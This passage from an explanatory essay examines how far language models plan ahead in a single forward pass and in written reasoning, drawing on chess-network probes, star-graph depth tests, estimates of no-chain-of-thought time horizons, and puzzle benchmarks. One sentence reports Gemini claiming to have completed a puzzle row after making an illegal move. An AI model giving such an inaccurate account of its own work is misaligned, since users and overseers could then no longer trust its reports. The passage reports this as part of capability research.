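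Models also seem to plan only a short way ahead in their written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict the next eight tokens of its reasoning. For the next two, the right token was among the five best guesses more than half the time. Predictions reached further only when the reasoning followed a regular pattern, as in working out whether a number is odd or even. This is a strict test, since a person can know where an argument is going without knowing its exact words.

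Choosing a rhyme shows that a model can hold a goal and write toward it. It shows little about search, because many sensible lines can end in "rabbit". A puzzle normally supplies the goal, and the difficulty is finding one of the few sequences of moves that reach it.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and co-authors studied the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that usually runs alongside it. In positions with a single best line of play, a small probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations 92% of the time. Changing the activations for the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Leela's network is a transformer, so transformers can learn to look ahead in a single pass. But Leela trained on enormous numbers of chess games, and a language model gets far less practice at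 any one puzzle.

### How many steps fit in one pass?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can look ahead without writing out intermediate steps. They gave models a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from one source. If the branches from the source S run A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I, and the target is F, the model must name D, the first point on the way from S to F. The first points all look alike, so the model can find the answer only by following the connections.

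The team trained the models on graphs of a single depth and gave credit only for the right answer. A small eight-layer transformer learned three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

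The limit on planning depth seems to come mainly from what the models learned. Models trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some graphs of up to eight. In earlier work by Saparov and co-authors, small transformers trained on shallow and deep problems together handled at least 15 steps in one pass.

On graphs deeper than they could solve, the fine-tuned models mostly named a point on the right branch that was too close to the target, such as E instead of D. They had followed the right path back from the target and stopped early. Models trained to write the path out solved graphs of 20 steps, the deepest in the test, after only 20 training updates.

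Xu and colleagues describe this task as planning, but working backwards from F involves no choices, because each point has only one point before it. The model is in effect doing a chain of lookups, which is closer to execution than to search. A cube offers a choice of turns at every step, so completing seven steps on a star graph doesn't suggest that a model could find a seven-move cube solution without writing anything down.

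Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues made a broader measurement in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They had 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, answer questions from 43 benchmarks without reasoning first. For each model, they estimated how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. These estimates have doubled roughly every 373 days, although the data are consistent with anything from 167 to 691 days.

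Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that the older model o3-mini needed to answer a question correctly. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could do about 1,500 tokens' worth of work without writing any of it down. Measured in human time, the figure would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continues.

Three minutes of human work can't be compared directly with seven steps on a graph. The benchmarks behind the three-minute figure include some factual recall, which a person has to work out or look up and a model may already know. A forward pass can also do many computations in parallel, while the star graph requires steps that depend on one another. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many questions, which adds to the uncertainty. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit, since better prompting might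 raise them.

### Do models imitate plans or carry them out badly?

An outside solver would help a model that can't search for a plan, and it would also help one that finds good plans but makes mistakes carrying them out. Both explanations therefore predict a large gain in accuracy with a solver, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

The evidence that models imitate planning is that they often write something that looks like a solution without working one out. Gemini claimed to have completed the top row of the 8-puzzle after an illegal diagonal move. All four models in that study wandered or went in circles even when they were given the position and the legal moves. In Su and colleagues' Hanoi test, models that returned to an earlier position often repeated their previous choice there. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems when random strings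 replaced the names, as one would expect if it had partly relied on having seen similar problems.

But imitation can't account for the successes. GPT-5 solved 15 of 50 random 8-puzzles without code, while 50 random slides would solve one less than once in a thousand tries. Corrêa and colleagues' results are stronger evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, solved more of their problems than the best planner, and renaming everything lowered its score only a little. Some of those problems had hundreds of objects, and their solutions can't have been in its training data.

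The evidence for bad execution comes mostly from tasks where the model already has a method. The 2025 models failed on the Tower of Hanoi even with the procedure in the prompt. On LongCoT-mini, GPT-5.2 used advice well when it could run code but made no use of it when it had to reason in text. On the star graphs, the fine-tuned models found the right branch but stopped too soon.

Bad execution can't explain a poor choice of a single move, however. In Anand and Shareghi's cube test, Gemini 2.5 Pro only had to pick one of four turns, but it did little better than guessing when the cube was five moves from solved. The models of 2025 were weak at search when they had no rule to follow, and they were also unreliable at following rules.

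Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that search in written reasoning improved a great deal in the months that followed, but not that long reasoning became reliable in general. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved only 6.1% of LongCoT, and without a score for the newer model, it is unclear how much of that weakness remains.
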